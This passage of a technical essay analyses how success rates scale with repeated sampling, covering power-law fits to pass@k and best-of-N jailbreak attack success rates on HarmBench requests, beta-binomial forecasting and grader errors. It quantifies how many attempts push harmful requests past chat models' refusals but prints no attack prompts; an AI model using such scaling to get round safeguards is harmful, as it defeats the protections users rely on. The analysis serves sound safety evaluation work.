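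Another weakness of the HarmBench data is that sampling on each request stopped at the first success, so each successful request supplies little more than one waiting time. A request with p = 0.001 has a 10% chance of succeeding within about 105 attempts and a 10% chance of needing more than 2,300. An estimate of p from one waiting time can therefore easily be off by a factor of several, which spreads out the histogram of p. The aggregate curve is less affected, because the share of requests that have succeeded within k attempts can be counted without estimating p.

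### The model without a hard tail

Of the seven chat models, only Llama 3 8B Instruct had a −log(ASR@k) that fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty distribution, which had no group of requests with p close to zero, since all 159 requests succeeded within the 10,000 attempts allowed.

This fits the theory, but I think it is a weak test. Once every request has succeeded, ASR@k is 100% and −log(ASR@k) is zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show, so the plotted curve has to plunge before that point whatever distribution the requests came from. That all requests succeeded and that the curve fell faster than a power law are therefore largely the same observation. A stronger test would compare the shape of the curve while a few dozen requests were still unsuccessful.

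A larger set of requests could also have a small tail even though these 159 show none. Since none of the 159 needed more attempts than the budget allowed, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar requests that would is about 1.9%. The formula for GPT-4o Mini leaves 3.8% unsuccessful at 10,000 attempts, so the exception and the nearest ordinary case may differ by only a few requests.

One exception in seven is also an unreliable estimate of how common exceptions are. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that researchers pay more attention to benchmarks that show a striking pattern such as a power law. If so, models and benchmarks without such a pattern are underrepresented in the published curves.

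### Wrong answer keys and lucky guesses

After 10,000 attempts per task, rare grading errors matter as much as rare successes. Llama 3 70B Instruct solved all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for the remaining one was wrong. A curve fitted to those data would include a task on which correct reasoning always counts as a failure, so the share of unsolved tasks could hardly fall below 1/128, or 0.8%, however good the model.

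The programming benchmarks have more such tasks. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of 122 CodeContests problems on programs that the benchmark lists as correct, and some of those programs failed on 35 of the problems. Some of these problems accept several outputs while the tests accept only one, so a model has to write a correct program that also produces the particular output the tests expect. This lowers p without making the programming problem harder. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. Such tests can fail a correct repair, and on some issues the same program can pass in one run and fail in another. The results were similar when those issues were removed.

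Graders can also credit lucky guesses, a particular worry in mathematics, where they see only the final answer. A model that guesses small whole numbers will sometimes be right. This hardly matters at p = 0.5, but a guess that is right once in 5,000 attempts will usually make an unsolved problem count as solved within 10,000 attempts. By its fitted formula, Pythia 70M solves about a quarter of the MATH problems in 10,000 attempts, and many of those successes are probably guesses. Brown and colleagues checked the written reasoning behind 105 correct answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K and found over 90% of it valid. But only 15 of those answers came from problems with p below 10%, and three of the 15 were for the problem with the wrong answer key. The check also covered a much stronger model on easier problems, so it is weak evidence about successes at p = 1 in 5,000.

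Part of a measured hard tail may result from how the graders score answers. An exponent fitted to that tail can still predict how the same model will score on the same benchmark with more attempts, but it is a less reliable measure of how hard the problems are.

### Most of the curve lies outside the theorem's range

The theorem that links the exponent to the density near p = 0 holds for large k, when almost all tasks have at least one success. In that range, −log(pass@k) is close to the share of unsolved tasks, and the two differ by at most about 5% once pass@k exceeds 90%. According to the formula, only three of the thirteen fitted curves in the table exceed 90% within 10,000 attempts.

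Elsewhere on the curve, the two quantities fall at quite different rates. For Pythia 70M, the fitted formula gives an unsolved share of 88% after 1,000 attempts and 74% after 10,000. Over that range the unsolved share falls with an exponent of 0.07, while the fitted b is 0.19. The corresponding figures for Pythia 12B are much closer, at 0.33 and 0.37, because that model solves most of the problems.

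When pass@k is small, the curve mainly reflects the easiest tasks. As long as kp is small for every task, pass@k is roughly k times the mean of p, and a few easy tasks can account for most of that mean. Gemma 2B's rise from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests mainly reflects the easiest 7% of the problems. It contains almost no information about how difficulty is spread over the other 93%, which determine the curve's tail exponent.

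Claiming that the line is straight from k = 1 therefore goes beyond what the theorem supports. The Gumbel result in *DecompRL* implies that such a line fixes the whole distribution of the number of attempts, including the easy end. Many difficulty distributions have the right density near zero but give a curved line at small k. If real curves are nearly straight there too, that empirical regularity needs another explanation.

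The straight-line fit for Pythia 160M isn't very exact at the ends. It gives a pass@1 of 0.14%, about half the 0.27% that Brown and colleagues measured, and 50 unsolved problems after 10,000 attempts, compared with the actual 55.

Another observation by Brown and colleagues also sits awkwardly with a fixed exponent. They plotted pass@k against log k for models of the same family and found S-shaped curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways. If one model needs s times fewer attempts than another at every level of success, the formula becomes

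a (sk)^(−b) = (a s^(−b)) k^(−b),

so a changes and b stays the same. The fitted values of b nevertheless rise from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. One explanation is that the models share a curve that gets steeper with k, and that the larger models are further along it. In that case each fitted b is an average slope over one stretch of the curve, and none of them is a permanent tail exponent. It is also possible that the exponents really differ and that the shifted curves only look alike, since Brown and colleagues judged the similarity from an overlay of the plots.

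### A finite benchmark ends in an exponential

A benchmark with P tasks has the unsolved share

U(k) = (1/P) [(1 − p₁)^k + (1 − p₂)^k + … + (1 − p_P)^k].

If every p is above zero, the term for the hardest task, with success probability p_min, eventually dominates this sum of exponentials. The curve then becomes (1 − p_min)^k/P, even if the tasks come from a population that follows a power law.

The change becomes visible around the point where the power law would leave less than one task unsolved. Setting P a k^(−b) = 1 gives k = (Pa)^(1/b), which is about 20 million attempts for Pythia 12B on 128 problems and about 400,000 for GPT-4o Mini on 159 requests. Both are far more than the 10,000 attempts that anyone tried. If the fits are right, the finite size of these benchmarks did not produce or hide a bend in the measured curves.

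Stronger models run out of unsolved problems much sooner. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000, leaving two of the 128 problems unsolved. The unsolved share fell with an average exponent of 0.52 between those two points. The exponent would have been 0.67 if one problem had remained and 0.43 if three had. A difference of one problem either way gives a range of exponents nearly as wide as the range in the whole table.

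Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, instead interpret a fast final drop as a real crossover from a power law to exponential decay, which occurs when even the hardest prompts have a success probability above some floor.

A larger benchmark could distinguish the two explanations. If the drop occurs because the benchmark has too few hard tasks, adding tasks from the same source will usually add harder ones and move the drop to larger k. If p has a floor across the whole population of tasks, the drop would stay near the reciprocal of that floor. Running more attempts on the same tasks doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same exponential.

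### Power law or log-normal

The most plausible alternative to a power-law tail is a log-normal distribution of p, under which the curve's exponent keeps rising with k. The two can be hard to tell apart, as the Pythia 160M results show. A log-normal with a median p of 1 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of 2.6 in the natural logarithm of p (with values above 1 counted as 1) matches both success rates that Brown and colleagues measured, 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The table compares this log-normal with the power-law formula that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted.

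| Attempts k | pass@k, fitted power law | pass@k, log-normal | Exponent of the log-normal's −log(pass@k) since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.26% | |
| 10 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 16% | 8.4% | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 27% | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 61% | 57% | 0.37 |

Over all four factors of ten, the log-normal is clearly curved. At 100 attempts it predicts about 11 solved problems out of 128, while the power law predicts 21. The power law is probably more accurate in the middle because it was fitted to the whole measured curve, whereas the log-normal was chosen to match the ends. These data therefore count somewhat against this particular log-normal.

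Over shorter ranges of k, the difference almost disappears. If the log-normal were correct and an evaluator drew a straight line on the log-log plot from k = 10 to k = 1,000, the largest gap between the line and the curve at the values in the table would be two problems out of 128, at k = 100. With a line from 10 to 10,000, the largest gap would be about nine problems, slightly under two standard errors for a benchmark of that size. An evaluator whose data cover two or three factors of ten in k and a hundred or so tasks could therefore easily report a power law when there isn't one.

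The choice between a power law and a log-normal affects extrapolation a good deal. For Pythia 160M, the fitted power law predicts that 13% of the problems will remain unsolved after a million attempts, while the log-normal predicts 3.4%.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports a run of 10,000 attempts at each of up to 400 prompts. The local exponent, which is the slope over a short range of k, rose from about 0.1 to above 2 without levelling off. A log-normal naturally produces such a rise, but a power law with a fixed exponent can't. This evidence covers only the models and prompts in that run, so the Pythia curves on MATH could still have a different shape.

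### What the standard tests require

Scientists in other fields have long claimed power laws based on straight-line fits to log-log plots. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a stricter three-step procedure that has become standard.

1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the data most probable, together with the smallest value above which the power law applies.
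2. Measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted law. Then generate artificial datasets from the fitted law and see how often they show a larger gap. If fewer than 10% do, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal by the ratio of their likelihoods.

Passing the second step means only that the data are consistent with a power law. A small dataset can pass because it is too small to reveal the misfit, and a log-normal fitted to the same data may pass as well.

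Clauset and colleagues used artificial data to show why the straight-line method needs replacing. They drew 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting straight lines to log-log histograms gave estimates between 1.19 and 1.5, while maximum likelihood gave 2.50 for continuous data and 2.49 for whole numbers. Fitting lines to the cumulative distribution was much more accurate, and one fit gave 2.4869, but that estimate was off by more than 40 times its stated error of 0.0003.

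A pass@k curve is a cumulative distribution of the number of attempts to a first success, so the milder problem applies here. The fitted exponents may be close to the average slope, but a tight fit doesn't show that they are accurate. The points on the curve are correlated because the same tasks are used to compute pass@100 and pass@1,000. Brown and colleagues report the error of each fit over 100 points, but those points contain at most 128 tasks' worth of information about how difficulty varies.

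The exponent of Clauset and colleagues is b + 1 here, and their formula for its standard error becomes b/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the tail. Suppose the tail starts at 1,000 attempts. By the fitted formula, Pythia 12B has 35 of the 128 problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts and 16 unsolved after 10,000. For those 16, an evaluator knows only that the first success takes more than 10,000 attempts. The standard procedure assumes every value is known, so it must be adapted for these cut-off observations. Roughly, only the 19 problems solved between those two points help determine the exponent, so the standard error is 0.37/√19, or about 0.085. An exponent of 0.37 then has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.54.

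Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of p by maximum likelihood and treat the tasks with no successes as a group of known size and unknown p, which handles the cut-off properly. The exponent from this method agrees closely with the one from a straight-line fit for the Pythia models, and less closely for the HarmBench data. The agreement shows that their distribution reproduces the measured curve. It doesn't rule out a log-normal, which might reproduce the curve equally well over part of its range, or show that the distribution holds for tasks with p far below 1 in 10,000.

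The datasets therefore fall short of what the standard procedure needs, mainly because they have too few tasks. With 128 tasks and a curve like Pythia 12B's, the exponent of the unsolved share can be estimated once from 100 to 1,000 attempts and again from 1,000 to 10,000. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.1, so a drift of less than 0.2 would be indistinguishable from noise. Detecting a drift of 0.1 four times out of five would take about a thousand tasks with 10,000 attempts each, or ten million attempts per model. An evaluator could avoid most of those attempts by stopping at the first success on each task, since the test needs only the number of attempts up to that success.

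## Predicting success at many attempts from few: beta and mixture models

With 100 attempts at each task, the standard unbiased estimator gives pass@k only up to k = 100. Forecasting pass@10,000 requires an assumption about the tasks still unsolved after 100 attempts.

The plug-in estimator, which puts a task's observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives an estimate for any k, but a poor one. It treats a task with no successes as unsolvable. A task with one success in 100 attempts gets p = 1%, which implies a 99.996% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per task, the forecast of pass@1,000 is therefore almost exactly the measured pass@100. Two of the studies below use this estimator as their baseline, so their improvements may look large partly because the baseline is weak.

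### Straight lines through the curve

Evaluators usually forecast pass@k by estimating it for every k from 1 to n, plotting the logarithm of −log(pass@k) against log k, fitting a line by least squares and extending it to the k of interest. The fitted line corresponds to −log(pass@k) = a k^(−b), the formula that Brown and colleagues used.

Least squares works best when points are independent and equally precise. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the points on a pass@k curve are neither. For a single task, every point is computed from the same count of successes. Precision also varies widely along the curve. For a task with p = 1% and 100 attempts, the standard error is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100. In addition, a power law may hold only at large k, so a line fitted to small k can follow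 a group of easier tasks and miss the slower decay that takes over later.

Kazdan and colleagues found that straight-line fits gave the worst forecasts of the methods they compared, often with success rates above 100%. I doubt this result carries over to Brown and colleagues' formula. The regression that Kazdan and colleagues print fits a line to −log(pass@k), not to its logarithm, which implies that pass@k grows as a power of k. If pass@10 is 20% and pass@100 is 40%, under that regression the success rate doubles with each tenfold increase in attempts, reaching 80% at 1,000 and 160% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues' formula, fitted to the same two points, gives 59% and 74%.

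### Fitting the distribution of p

Schaeffer and colleagues first fit the difficulty distribution, then derive the curve from it. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into bins, the lowest running from 0 to 1/n, and count the tasks whose observed rate c/n falls in each bin. They then choose the beta or Kumaraswamy distribution, rescaled to have a suitable largest p, that makes those counts most probable. To forecast the success rate for any k, they average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

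According to Schaeffer and colleagues, this method estimates the tail exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit, or matches that fit's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. They showed this on synthetic data, for which they had chosen the true exponent. On real data, they showed only that the two methods roughly agree when both use every available attempt, which doesn't test forecasts from a small sample.

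Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, ran that test. The binned fit predicted pass@k better than their straight-line fit but consistently underestimated it at large k. In a simulation of 10,000 tasks with p uniform between 0 and 1 and 100 attempts each, the binned fit put too much weight near p = 0. They attribute this to the widths of the bins. Noise also causes error, because the method treats c/n as the exact value of p. A task with p = 2% has a 13% chance of no success in 100 attempts, which would put it in the bin for p below 1%.

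### The beta-binomial likelihood

The beta-binomial model does without bins. It assumes that p varies over tasks by a beta distribution and that the successes on each task are binomial. The probability of c successes in n attempts is then

C(n, c) B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y) is the beta function. The input is the number of successes and attempts for each task. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all tasks, finds the α and β that make the product largest, and forecasts

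pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

A task with no successes needs no special treatment. Its factor in the likelihood is the average of (1 − p)^n over the proposed beta distribution, which is the expected share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts. For Beta(0.4, 4) and 100 attempts, that share is 26%. Tasks can also have different numbers of attempts, which fitting a line to the average curve doesn't allow.

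Kazdan and colleagues tested the method against others on recorded data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They gave each method a small part of the record, usually averaging well under 100 attempts per problem, and compared its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts with the success rates in the full record. The beta-binomial forecasts came closest across models and datasets. Rescaling the distribution to lower its maximum p, which Schaeffer and colleagues had found necessary for a good fit, did not improve the forecasts.

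Collecting more attempts doesn't remove the error caused by a beta distribution with the wrong shape. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, as the number of attempts at every task grows without limit, the forecast for a fixed k converges to the one from the best-fitting beta distribution. That forecast can differ from the benchmark's true success rate, even though unlimited attempts would give the evaluator every task's p.

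### Extra attempts on hard tasks

Whether an easy task has p = 25% or p = 75% hardly affects a forecast at large k. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. The likelihood remains valid because the rule depends only on results already in the data.

Their theoretical support for the rule concerns a simpler case, the plug-in estimator when every p is known. There the best number of attempts at a task is proportional to

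√(p (1 − p)^(2k−1)).

This expression peaks at p = 1/(2k), which is 1 in 2,000 for a forecast of pass@1,000, and declines for easier and harder tasks. The rule has no such peak, which is a problem when a benchmark includes an unsolvable task. That task stays at zero successes, so once every other task has been solved at least once, all the remaining attempts go to it. The proof of convergence excludes this case by assuming that every p is strictly between 0 and 1. An evaluator could limit the wasted attempts by capping the number allowed for each task.

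Kazdan and colleagues could isolate the benefit of the rule only in simulations. It helped a great deal when p was uniform, and also when there were a few very hard tasks and many easy ones, such as one task at p = 0.0001 and the rest between 0.1 and 0.3. On real data, they compared the beta-binomial model using adaptively chosen attempts with the other methods using equal numbers of attempts per task, so the improvement due to the likelihood can't be separated from the improvement due to extra attempts on hard tasks.

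### Anchoring the forecast at a measured point

With equal numbers of attempts, the evaluator has a direct measurement of success at n, and a forecast can start from there. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the beta-binomial model to n attempts at each harmful request, keep only the exponent α, and forecast

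ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n/k)^α.

The measured ASR@n sets the level of the failure rate, and the model supplies its rate of decline. This avoids errors in β and allows for some departure from the beta distribution at small k, but it assumes that the power law already holds at n. For p distributed as Beta(0.4, 4), anchoring at 10 attempts predicts a success rate of 76.4% at 100, compared with the true 73.6%. Feng and colleagues correct for small n by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and k, which removes almost all of this error.

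They tested the estimator on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two models and two automatic graders. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the plug-in estimator. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in its table of results average 1.66.) Here are the six results for one of the graders, the HarmBench classifier:

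| Attack method | Model | Plug-in forecast of ASR@1000 | Anchored forecast | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| A | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| B | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| C | GPT-4.1-mini | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| C | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

The plug-in column is in effect the ASR@100, so its average error of 12 points is the rise between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Any reasonable extrapolation would be more accurate. Brown and colleagues' straight line is a better baseline. Feng and colleagues also fitted it, and found the anchored forecast more accurate in the two settings where they compared the methods, from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000.

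An error of 1.66 points is small, but the anchored forecast was too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two, so for a safety evaluation it usually understated the risk. The errors are also larger as a proportion of the requests that remain unsuccessful. For method C on Llama 3.1 8B, the forecast was 3.6% of requests still unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts, and the measured share was 1.3%. This could mean that the exponent rises with k, as it would if p followed a log-normal distribution.

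Feng and colleagues also turn the formula round to estimate how many attempts a given success rate requires:

k = n [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − target)]^(1/α).

In three cases they estimated from 200 attempts when ASR would reach 95%. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. None of these extrapolates far. Over longer ranges the power 1/α magnifies any error in α. Cutting the unsuccessful share from 20% to 5% takes 32 times as many attempts if α is 0.4 and about 100 times as many if it is 0.3. (The paper describes a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.)

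In a simulation with 159 requests drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), 50 attempts per request gave estimates of α and β almost as precise as 1,000 attempts did. Fifty attempts give little information about requests with p near 1 in 1,000, but the beta distribution's shape at moderate p determines its shape near zero. If an evaluator knew the exact p of 128 tasks from Beta(0.4, 4), the standard error of α would be about 0.04. The estimate for Pythia 12B in the previous section, which used only the tail and assumed nothing about the easier tasks, had a standard error of about 0.085. The smaller standard error is valid only if the easy and hard tasks belong to the same beta distribution.

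### A ranking that reverses

Feng and colleagues found that method A had a higher ASR@1 against GPT-4.1-mini than method B, but B had overtaken it by 15 attempts and was ahead by 17 points at 1,000. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, A's unsuccessful share fell with an exponent of about 0.17, compared with about 0.49 for B.

If p follows a beta distribution, the success rate in one attempt is the mean of p, α/(α + β), while the rate of improvement at large k depends on α alone. A method that does worse in one attempt can therefore do better over many. For example, a method with p distributed as Beta(0.2, 0.6) succeeds 25% of the time in one attempt, and a method with Beta(0.5, 4.5) succeeds 10% of the time. The second catches up after about 18 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts it succeeds on 93% of requests, compared with 80% for the first.

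A more precise estimate of single-attempt success would not reveal such a reversal. In *Don’t Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues point out that pass@k from few trials often gives unstable rankings of models, and they recommend ranking by a Bayesian estimate of the underlying success probability. That ranking is more stable, but it reflects success on a single attempt, so an evaluator who cares about a thousand attempts also needs the exponent.

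### Mixtures of beta distributions

A benchmark may contain groups of tasks that no single beta distribution describes. Tironi and colleagues therefore model the density of p as a weighted sum of up to four beta densities, again fitted to the counts by maximum likelihood. The mixture gives pass@k and Pass^k for every k, because each is a weighted sum of the formulas for the components.

The number of beta components is chosen by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a good fit but penalises extra parameters. Each additional component adds three parameters: α, β and its weight. With 30 tasks, a second component is added only if it makes the data at least 164 times as probable.

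Tironi and colleagues tested the method on 104 groups, each pairing one model with one benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per task. They fitted the mixture to a few trials and compared its forecasts with direct estimates from all 80. The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, of forecasts for k = 60 made from five trials per task.

| Groups | Tasks in each | Metric | Plug-in error | Mixture error |
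|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, competition mathematics | 30 | pass@60 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| | | Pass^60 | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| 20, newer competition mathematics | 30–53 | pass@60 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| | | Pass^60 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| 4, graduate-level questions | 3,600 | pass@60 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| | | Pass^60 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

The number of tasks probably explains much of the difference between the last groups and the others. On one 30-task mathematics benchmark, the 95% intervals for pass@60 were 25 points wide on average. Every interval, across all 20 models, contained the direct estimate from 80 trials, but this is a lenient test because the intervals allow for a different draw of tasks and the direct estimate came from the same 30 tasks.

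The mixture loses its advantage once there are enough trials for a direct estimate. When k was no larger than the number of trials, the standard unbiased estimator of pass@k had a mean error of 0.88 points on the first set of groups, against 1.72 for the mixture. It was also more accurate on the other two sets. With 60 trials, even the plug-in estimator was more accurate than the mixture for pass@60 on both sets of mathematics benchmarks. These comparisons somewhat favor the direct estimators, because the trials they use are also part of the 80-trial reference. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the direct estimator when each task has at least k trials, and the mixture for larger k.

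BIC selected a single component in 95% of the fits, so most of these results are for the plain beta-binomial model. But on the benchmarks with 3,600 questions, it selected two or more components in 75% of the fits with at least 35 trials per question. The 95% figure therefore does not establish that difficulty usually follows a beta distribution, because a departure from one is harder to detect with less data.

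### Pooling information between tasks

The formulas so far forecast the success rate on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. An evaluator who cares more about the particular tasks on the benchmark can combine each task's own counts with information from the other tasks. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues do this for coding tasks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. They estimate a distribution of p from all the tasks together, update it for each task using that task's counts, and average the resulting forecasts.

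If the pooled distribution of p is Beta(α, β), the updated distribution for a task with c successes in n attempts is Beta(α + c, β + n − c). With a pooled distribution of Beta(0.4, 4), the forecast chance of at least one success in 1,000 new attempts is 61% for a task with no successes in 100 attempts and 96% for a task with one. The plug-in estimator gives 0% and 99.996%, so the result of a single attempt can change its forecast almost completely. Pooling makes the forecast less sensitive to single attempts, but for a task with no successes the forecast depends heavily on the assumed family, because the task's results are evidence only that p is small.

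### What n attempts leave undetermined

With n attempts per task, the data determine only the first n moments of the difficulty distribution (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n), so they can support only a limited number of components, as Tironi and colleagues point out. A mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, so five attempts per task can identify at most two components. The estimates of the moments are also noisy because the number of tasks is finite.

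Suppose a benchmark has 150 tasks, and 30 of them (20%) show no success in 100 attempts each. The table gives the share of all 150 tasks that would remain unsolved after more attempts, under four assumptions about those 30.

| Assumption about the 30 tasks | Unsolved at 1,000 | Unsolved at 10,000 | Unsolved at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsolvable | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half unsolvable, half with p = 0.0001 | 19% | 14% | 10% |
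| All with p = 0.0001 | 18% | 7% | Below 0.001% |
| Power-law tail with exponent 0.4 | 8% | 3% | 1.3% |

If all 30 tasks have p = 0.0001, the chance that none is solved in 100 attempts each is 74%. If they are all unsolvable, it is 100%. Seeing no successes therefore hardly favours either assumption, although they lead to very different predictions for 100,000 attempts.

An evaluator can learn more about the last row from the number of successes on each task. Under a beta distribution, the ratio of tasks with exactly one success to tasks with none is nα/(β + n − 1), which is close to α when n is much larger than β. With α = 0.4, about 12 tasks should have exactly one success, alongside the 30 tasks with none. If no tasks have only one, two or three successes, a single beta distribution describes the benchmark poorly, and a forecast based on it deserves little trust.

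A beta distribution puts no tasks at exactly p = 0, so all these models predict that pass@k eventually reaches 100%. An evaluator could add a share of unsolvable tasks as another parameter, but the data often wouldn't be enough to determine it, for the reason just given. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) found that altering a model's internal activations led it to solve some mathematics problems on which it had shown no success. This suggests that a record of no successes is not proof that a problem is beyond the model, but, as they say, it doesn't show that p is above zero in ordinary sampling.

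The published tests use far fewer attempts than the range where these differences matter most. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not measure p below about 1 in 10,000, and they note that developers may need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude larger. Tironi and colleagues extrapolated over a shorter range, by a factor of 12, and Feng and colleagues by a factor of 10. On benchmarks like the ones tested, good results over a factor of 10 support the last row of the table at 1,000 attempts, because a beta distribution produces a power-law tail, but they don't show that the same power law continues to 10,000 or 100,000 attempts.

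### Independent attempts and feedback

Every forecast above treats the attempts at a task as independent draws with the same p. This is a good approximation for separate samples from an unchanged model. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems by Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B Instruct model. A problem's success rate hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce. The remaining correlation was 0.0007, which corresponds to p shifting by about one percentage point on a typical problem. The experiment provides little evidence about the hard tail, because a problem with p = 0.0001 would usually have no successes in any session.

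Attempts are not independent when later ones use the results of earlier ones, as when a model repairs a program after seeing which tests failed. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods. For example, someone guessing at random among four answers has a 68% chance of finding the right one within four independent guesses, but is certain to find it if told after each wrong guess that it was wrong and never repeats one.

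McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured the effect on real benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six frontier models submit answers repeatedly within a single run. In one condition, the model received a correct-or-incorrect verdict after each submission or, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, a partial score. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement. The table shows the gain in percentage points from the first submission to the highest cumulative success rate.

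| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on final success only for the first two benchmarks. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence that feedback doesn't help, since the test used just 12 of its problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback multiplied the gain from further submissions by 2.7, so a forecast based on results without feedback would have been far too low.

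Even without feedback, these submissions are not independent attempts, because the model can see its own earlier answers. It may avoid a failed approach or keep repeating it. A beta-binomial model fitted to separate attempts could therefore overestimate or underestimate success in a long run with many submissions. People trying to make a model misbehave also learn from their failures, so a forecast of ASR@k from independent attempts is not an upper limit on their success rate.

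### Without a reliable checker

When no checker can pick out a correct attempt, a common substitute in mathematics is voting, which takes the model's most frequent answer. Bay and Yearick compared voting with a perfect checker. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct produced a correct answer at least once in 10,000 attempts on practically every problem, but its most frequent answer was correct on only 87%. On the 500 harder problems, the smaller model reached 88% with a perfect checker and 256 attempts, while voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

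Voting levels off because more attempts only make it clearer which answer is the most common. If that answer is wrong, extra attempts reduce the chance that the vote comes out right by luck. Where voting levels off depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on the difficulty distribution. If p = 30% on a problem, the correct answer wins the vote when the errors are scattered over many answers, but loses when 40% of attempts give the same wrong one. In the second experiment, p exceeded one half on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the voting successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong.

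A checker that occasionally accepts a wrong answer inflates the measured success rate at many attempts. If it accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, an unsolvable task has a 63% chance of counting as solved within 1,000 attempts. A beta-binomial model fitted to such data would predict the checker's mistakes along with the model's successes.

For method B on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR@1000 of 97.6% with one grader and 88.0% with the other. Changing the grader therefore moved the result by nearly 10 points, more than the largest of their twelve forecasting errors, which was 6 points.

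## What happens to the tail as models improve

The forecasts so far are for one unchanged model. Further training changes p on every task, and the same rise in average p can come with very different changes in the hard tail. Suppose p follows Beta(0.4, 4) before training, and training doubles pass@1. The table shows three distributions that p could follow after training.

| Distribution of p | Tail exponent b | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
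|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: Beta(0.4, 4) | 0.4 | 9.1% | 74% | 89% |
| After: Beta(0.89, 4) | 0.89 | 18.2% | 95% | 99.3% |
| After: Beta(0.4, 1.8) | 0.4 | 18.2% | 81% | 93% |
| After: Beta(0.1, 0.45) | 0.1 | 18.2% | 48% | 59% |

In the last row, the trained model does better than the untrained model on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. The untrained model overtakes it at the sixth attempt.

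### A model in which training steepens the curve

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a case simple enough to solve by hand. A pretrained network turns each input into numerical features, and training fits only a linear function that predicts a number from them. The correct answer to each input is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the features and whose variance is σ²/τ, where τ varies between inputs. Inputs with small τ are hard because their answers scatter widely. Levi draws τ from a gamma distribution, for which the share of inputs with τ below a small value t is proportional to t^(b₀/2). The constant b₀ (β in the paper) describes the task and doesn't depend on training.

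The learner trains on N inputs, each with one answer. In the test, the evaluator draws k fresh answers for a new input and counts it as solved if any of them is within a small tolerance of the learner's fixed prediction. With language models, the correct answer is fixed and the attempts vary, but Levi argues that this reversal affects constants and not the exponent.

For a small tolerance, the success probability of one draw is approximately

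p ≈ c √τ exp(−Δ²τ/(2σ²)),

where Δ is the gap between the prediction and the centre of the bell curve, and c depends on σ and the tolerance. If training has closed the gap, p is proportional to √τ, so the share of inputs with p below a small x is proportional to x^(b₀). The unsolved share then falls as k^(−b₀), by the theorem that links the density near zero to the exponent.

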